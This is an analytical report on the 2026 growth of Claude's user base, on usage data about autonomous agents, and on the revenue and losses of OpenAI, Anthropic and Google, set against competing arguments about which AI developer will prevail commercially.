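Developers' enthusiasm for Claude took off with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. Businesses followed fairly quickly, and by mid-2025 Anthropic had about a third of enterprise use by Menlo Ventures' estimate, though Claude still had less than 2% of web visits. The public began to follow in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with coding.

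**March 2026.** Claude's web visits rose by 111% from February to March. Several things had happened in the preceding weeks:

- After Cowork's release in January, updates to Claude raised fears about the software industry's future and unsettled Wall Street, according to the US news site KQ2.
- After Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February, Claude rose from about 42nd in Apple's chart into the top ten.
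- On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to allow "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal.
- On Saturday 28 February, Claude was the most downloaded app in the US. People were posting "Cancel ChatGPT" and guides to moving to Claude.

The Pentagon dispute can't explain all of this growth, because visits to Claude had already risen by 43% from January to February, and the dispute reached a crisis point only in the last two days of February. By 2 March, Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. But the timing suggests that the dispute and the boycott contributed a good deal to the March jump.

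Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. ChatGPT returned to the top of Apple's chart before the end of March, but visits to Claude kept rising in April and held at a higher level through the summer.

DeepSeek lost about half of its share of visits in the three months after its surge, whereas Claude's visits grew by more than 50% in the three months after March.

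Epoch AI's polls also suggest that the new use lasted, since about as many US adults used Claude weekly in early April as in mid-March. The first poll, in early March, took place after Claude had reached the top of Apple's chart, so the polls don't measure use before the surge. Only about one US adult in 33 used Claude that week, even though it was the country's most downloaded app, so a high chart position doesn't show that an app is widely used. Epoch AI warns that its three polls can't identify what caused the increase.

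Similarweb's data best show whether people came back. Claude's website had 111 million visitors in August 2026, including 82.5 million returning visitors, up from 16.8 million and 10.4 million a year earlier. Returning visitors grew about eightfold, while other visitors grew about four and a half times. If one-time curiosity had driven the growth, the second group would have grown faster.

Similarweb also found that 45% of new users were still visiting Claude's site after six months, up from 25%. But the data ended in August, when people who first visited in March had at most just reached six months, so the 45% mostly describes people who came before the boycott. Rijo also notes that a few figures in Similarweb's document don't match each other.

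Only 0.46% of Claude's web traffic came from paid links, and 73.6% was direct, as when someone types the address. Advertising may still have mattered, because a person who saw the Super Bowl advertisement and then typed "claude.ai" into her browser would count as direct traffic.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that heavy users were complaining in April that Claude's performance had declined. Some developers accused Anthropic of quietly downgrading its flagship, Opus 4.6. The next version also had a mixed reception. Yet Anthropic's revenue had tripled that year to an annual rate of $30 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026), and web visits were still climbing.

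Growth may have caused some of those complaints, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity as new customers arrived. People also complain most about tools they depend on, so angry posts can increase while use is rising. The increase may still be an early warning, and Claude's web visits did stop growing in May.

In October 2026, Claude's visits rose by 24% after five nearly flat months. This time the rise followed product changes. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and had begun merging Cowork into the Claude app.

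Claude's traffic grew through October, although traffic usually fades after a launch week. Weekday visits rose from about 43 million a day in the first full week to about 49 million in the last. The share of visits that ended after one page fell slightly, from 28.0% to 27.2%, so the added visits don't seem to have come mostly from people who glanced at the site and left.

Businesses also contributed to Claude's growth. Similarweb estimates that corporate logins to Claude rose by 14.1% in October and visits to its developer console rose by 37%, according to Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026). October had one more US working day than September, which accounts for about five points of the rise in logins.

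New models alone are a doubtful explanation. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and ChatGPT's visits rose by only 2% in October, less than in the same month of 2025. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, and Grok's visits fell by 1%. Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 and released Opus 5 in July with no noticeable effect on Claude's web traffic. The lower cost of the new models, the merged app, or the effect of three releases in quick succession may have made October different, but Momentic's data can't separate these.

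### Do autonomous agents already drive use?

Some of the excitement in 2026 is about autonomous agents rather than any single product. Many people in the technology industry believe that agents already run "software factories", which write code and close customer-service tickets around the clock without human direction. If such agents accounted for most use, businesses would use nearly as many tokens on Sundays as on Tuesdays, with about 14% of the week's total each day.

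Stevens tested this with Ramp's data. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian adds that token use follows card transactions by time of day. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

Sunday accounts for 6.3% of weekly tokens, so autonomous agents that run at the same rate every day can use at most 44% of the weekly total (7 × 6.3%). They would reach that limit only if nobody worked with AI on Sundays, so their true share is probably far lower. The limit was 69% in late 2025.

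Sunday use is probably not a reliable way to estimate agents' exact share of tokens. If human-directed use followed card transactions, with 6.5% on Sundays, and agents used 14.3% of their tokens on each day, then agents would have accounted for about 42% of tokens in late 2025 and none by the third quarter of 2026. A fall to zero is hard to believe, because developers sold more and better agents during that year. Sunday's share more likely fell because the early users included many programmers who worked at weekends, and office workers with more regular hours have since joined them.

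Firms very likely used more tokens on Sundays than before, even though Sunday's share of weekly use fell. For that to be true, weekly token use must have grown by more than about 56% between the two quarters, and volume on Ramp has been growing fast enough to make that very likely.

The weekly pattern also can't show how much an agent does after someone starts it. If a programmer spends a minute instructing an agent on Tuesday morning and it then works alone for six hours, all of its tokens still fall on a working day. A customer-service agent may also work unsupervised but be busy only when customers write in. These data are good evidence that most of Ramp's firms don't run software factories continuously, but much weaker evidence about how independently agents work from Monday to Friday.

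### When enthusiasm predicts adoption

Online enthusiasm has been a better guide to later use when the people expressing it could choose the product themselves and had a recurring use for it. Programmers who praised Claude in 2024 could select it in their coding tools immediately and had regular coding work to use it for. Many of the people who downloaded DeepSeek in January 2025 were probably curious about the news and had no task that ChatGPT couldn't already do.

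Many people who admired Fable 5 had suitable work for it, but often they weren't the ones paying. An engineer can want the best model while her finance department sets a cheaper default and her legal department objects to data retention. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't cost firms more per token, and it accounted for a quarter of OpenAI's tokens.

Distribution through a company's existing products can also turn attention into use. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 and its image generator, Nano Banana Pro, attracted wide attention. Monthly users of the Gemini app rose from 650 million to 750 million in a quarter, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the launch of Gemini 3 a "positive driver" of growth. It is unclear how much of that growth came from the excitement rather than from Gemini's place in Google's other products.

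The source of enthusiasm for a product seems to matter less than one might expect. Many people came to Claude in March because they were angry with OpenAI, but Claude's traffic held up. They may have stayed because Claude was already good at things they needed. If the boycott had sent them to a weaker product, it might have lasted only a fortnight.

These conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so it isn't surprising that they fit. SpaceXAI is a fairer test because its outcome isn't known yet. Kharazian thinks it could follow Anthropic's path, with Grok winning over programmers as Claude Code did and its popular agent, Grokbot, filling the role of Cowork. So far, the firms on Ramp that pay SpaceXAI seem to spend little on it. Its share of spending should rise over the next few months if those firms have found regular work for its models, but if they are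 only trying them, the number of paying firms could keep growing while spending barely moves.

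## Whether many users lead to revenue

ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, but Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $10 billion. Which company is "winning" depends on what the word means, and people use it in at least four senses:

- **Most users:** more people use its assistant than any other in a given period.
- **Most revenue:** its customers pay it the most, before any costs.
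- **Lasting profit:** it earns more than it spends, training included, for years and not just for one good quarter.
- **The means to train the next model:** it has the money, computing power and staff for another frontier model, whether customers, investors or a parent company pay for them.

A company can lead by one measure and not by another. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half between the second and third quarters, but its operating result went from a $974 million profit to a $567 million loss. OpenAI spends more than twice what it takes in, yet it can still afford to train models. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source who put the money on OpenAI's balance sheet at $130 billion.

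### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's figures come from its securities filing and are unaudited. OpenAI is private, and its figures come from investor documents and people who spoke to reporters (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
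| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Operating result including stock pay | about −$13.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's $567 million loss and OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss are defined differently. OpenAI's figure excludes the shares it gives employees, which cost another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic's figure includes its stock pay and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those items, Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15%, or about $2.5 billion. OpenAI's result was about $13 billion worse than Anthropic's whether or not these items are counted.

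Anthropic mainly blames its loss on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than its multi-year deals, Nolan reports.

Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable and the company must record the increase as a loss, although it pays no cash. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts these charges at $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss over nine months.

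### Sales through partners

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't fully comparable because the companies record some sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, which keeps a hypothetical $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which here would be $80. The developer ends up with $80 either way, so the method changes revenue and profit margins but not profit in dollars.

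Both methods comply with US accounting rules, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The choice between them depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

The difference caused confusion in September, when many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. That number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, while the figure by OpenAI's own method was $50 billion. If the same ratio applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would become $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from $7 billion to $3 billion. This is a rough estimate, because the share of sales that goes through partners may change from month to month.

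Annualized revenue is income from a short period extended over a full year. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's figure as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of customers' usage, though OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal expectations. At a steady $50 billion a year, fourth-quarter revenue would still be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because much of the third quarter's growth came late.

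Alphabet doesn't report Gemini's revenue separately, so there is no equivalent figure for it. Any total would depend on how much of the revenue from office contracts and search advertisements was credited to Gemini, because Google bundles it with other products. Alphabet might also consider Gemini worth its cost even if all it did was keep people from leaving Google Search, and that benefit would never appear as Gemini revenue.

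### Eight dollars per user

OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion, divided by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, is about $8 per user, or less than $3 a month. This overstates what consumers pay because it includes revenue from businesses. Business and consumer products each supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts the business share above half. Consumers therefore account for roughly $4 per weekly user per quarter.

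Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In early December, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve weekly users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that this total includes business plans, while the 50 million OpenAI reported in February covered only consumers. OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The February total was therefore about 59 million, so the number of paying users grew by about 70% rather than doubling.

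ChatGPT's audience is still valuable. OpenAI earned roughly $5 billion from consumers in the third quarter, while Anthropic earned about $3.6 billion from subscriptions, if they made up the same 21% of its revenue as over the first nine months. Anthropic's advantage comes from metered use, which on the same assumption earned it $13.4 billion, more than OpenAI's entire reported revenue.

Advertising could earn money from the other eleven in twelve users. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called them a "last resort" (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Annualized advertising revenue reached $1 billion by the end of August, $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

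The last of these figures extends one of the busiest shopping periods over a whole year, so $2 billion is the safer estimate. That is less than $2 a year for each of the about 1.1 billion people who don't pay. Days before the August announcement, some ad agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was equivalent to about $44 billion a year. Consumers could in principle cover it in several ways:

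| Source of the extra money | What OpenAI would need |
|---|---|
| Advertising alone | About $46 billion a year, 23 times the pre-holiday rate, or around $41 per non-paying user |
| Subscriptions alone, at $20 a month | About 180 million more subscribers, so that nearly one in four weekly users paid |
| Both | $15 billion a year from advertising and about 130 million more subscribers |

The table's figures are optimistic because they leave out the cost of earning the new income. Subscribers use more computing power than free users, and some plans cost less than $20. But consumer revenue doesn't have to close the gap alone, because OpenAI's business revenue is also growing, and the company could spend less on training and research.

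### The largest audience wins

The argument for OpenAI starts from its reach.

1. Income from advertising and subscriptions grows with the audience.
2. Training a model costs the same however many people use it.
3. So the developer with the largest audience can spread that cost over the most people, afford the best models and keep its audience.

The second premise is true of training but leaves out the cost of answering questions. Every reply uses computing power, so a free user who asks twice as many questions costs roughly twice as much to serve, and a large free audience can be expensive.

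OpenAI's recent growth also casts some doubt on the first premise. The company told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. If quarterly revenue from businesses also doubled, it rose from about $2.5 billion to about $5 billion and accounted for three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth.

One could argue that OpenAI has only begun to earn money from its users. Its quarterly revenue per weekly user was between $4 and $5 a year earlier and has nearly doubled since, while the number of users rose by half. Its advertising business is less than a year old. Having many users also helps OpenAI sell to employers, because their staff already know ChatGPT.

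This answer is reasonable, but it holds only if advertisers pay many times what they pay now. Their willingness depends on how often people buy something after seeing an ad beside a chatbot's answer, and OpenAI has published little about that.

### The business supplier wins

Anthropic's results are the best evidence for a different argument.

1. Businesses pay for the work a model does, so a customer's bill can grow many times over.
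2. They will pay more for a better model, because mistakes cost them staff time.
3. So the developer whose models businesses prefer earns the most, and can spend the most on staying ahead.

However, business customers who came for better or cheaper work can leave for the same reason. A few heavy spenders supply most of the money and tend to use several developers, so they can move work between them quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

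People close to OpenAI partly blame its flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, released in mid-November. The model can't explain the whole plateau, because annualized revenue had been level since September, but its reception seems to have hurt sales within weeks. A single disappointing release could do the same to Anthropic.

The slowdown looks less serious in dollars. Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use must have added about $6 billion, with price cuts offsetting only a tenth of that. Growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. A developer that loses a customer's next project may also still keep the customer, and OpenAI's revenue flattened but did not fall.

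These points are better evidence of Anthropic's lead in revenue than of its chances of lasting profit. Its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% in a quarter when its sales rose sharply, because it had to buy expensive computing power to meet demand. The margin should recover if the cheaper long-term capacity arrives on time and customers stay, but if demand weakens first, Anthropic will have committed to capacity it can't use.

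### The company with its own distribution and cash wins

A third argument favours Google, and to some extent Microsoft and Meta.

1. Staying at the frontier takes tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it committed long before any return.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors or lenders to provide that money, and either group can lose confidence.
3. Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay from the profits of other businesses, and offer their assistants to people who already use their products.
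4. So they will still be training models when the independent developers can no longer afford to.

OpenAI's fundraising gives some support to the second premise. In November it was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wanted, according to Forlini, citing the *Financial Times*.

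Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, while four quarters of revenue at the last quarter's level would total about $68 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the stated total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

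But neither company is about to run out of money. OpenAI's $130 billion would last almost three years at its expected 2026 cash burn of $45 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and its November share sale raised about $81 billion more. Microsoft's cash and distribution haven't been enough to make Copilot popular, and Gemini's share of web visits has fallen since June.

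One argument is that Google can withstand setbacks longer than OpenAI can. Google can lose market share for several years and try again, whereas a few bad quarters could make it much harder for OpenAI to raise money. Google can also gain from Anthropic's success because it owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The argument is therefore convincing about which companies can keep training models, but less useful for predicting which will have the most users or revenue, because three companies satisfy the third premise and have had very different results.

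### Nobody keeps a lead

The last argument is that none of these advantages will produce lasting profit.

1. Rivals match each new model within months.
2. Customers can move work from one model to another at little cost.
3. So developers cut prices until they barely cover the cost of running their models.
4. That leaves too little to pay for training the next one.

Falling prices hurt profit more than revenue. Suppose a developer charges $0.70 per million tokens and spends $0.30 on running the model, leaving $0.40 for training. If a rival forces the price down to $0.50, only $0.20 is left. The price falls by 29%, but the developer must sell twice as many tokens to raise the same amount for training. These costs are hypothetical, but the average price on Ramp fell further than in this example between March and September.

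New competitors keep entering the market. Google's Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter by early December, and Amazon had just released its first open model, Ergo, which was well received.

The argument's weak point is its first premise, that models are interchangeable. An early tester of GPT-6.2 publicly recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, and businesses still put more than two-thirds of their spending on Ramp into top models in October. Anthropic's adjusted profit is evidence against the argument's last step, because the company's operating costs include research and training as well as running its models.

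Defenders of the argument can accept all this and reply that a lead is temporary. Cheaper models will soon do the same work as today's best one, so its developer has to spend its profit on a successor. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs for as long as it is clearly the best. It makes a profit only if rivals take more than ten months to catch up. If they catch up in six months each time, the developer can lead in revenue and keep releasing excellent models without ever making money overall.

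One quarter of adjusted profit isn't enough to show how long a typical lead lasts or whether training costs will keep rising. If those costs level off, even short leads could become profitable.

### What the developers say success is for

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all present their commercial success as serving a larger purpose. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind says it builds AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Anthropic argues more specifically, in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how its model Claude should behave, that commercial success lets it study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies for handling dangerous capabilities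 within months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023, which is some evidence of this influence, though governments were also pressing for such policies. Critics reply that every strong competitor gives the others a reason to release models sooner and test them less, so even a cautious company can make the field less careful. OpenAI warned of such a race in its 2018 charter, and said in 2025 that it might relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Its place at the frontier may have reduced the danger if rivals would otherwise have moved just as fast with weaker safeguards, but it may have added to the danger if its success made them hurry.
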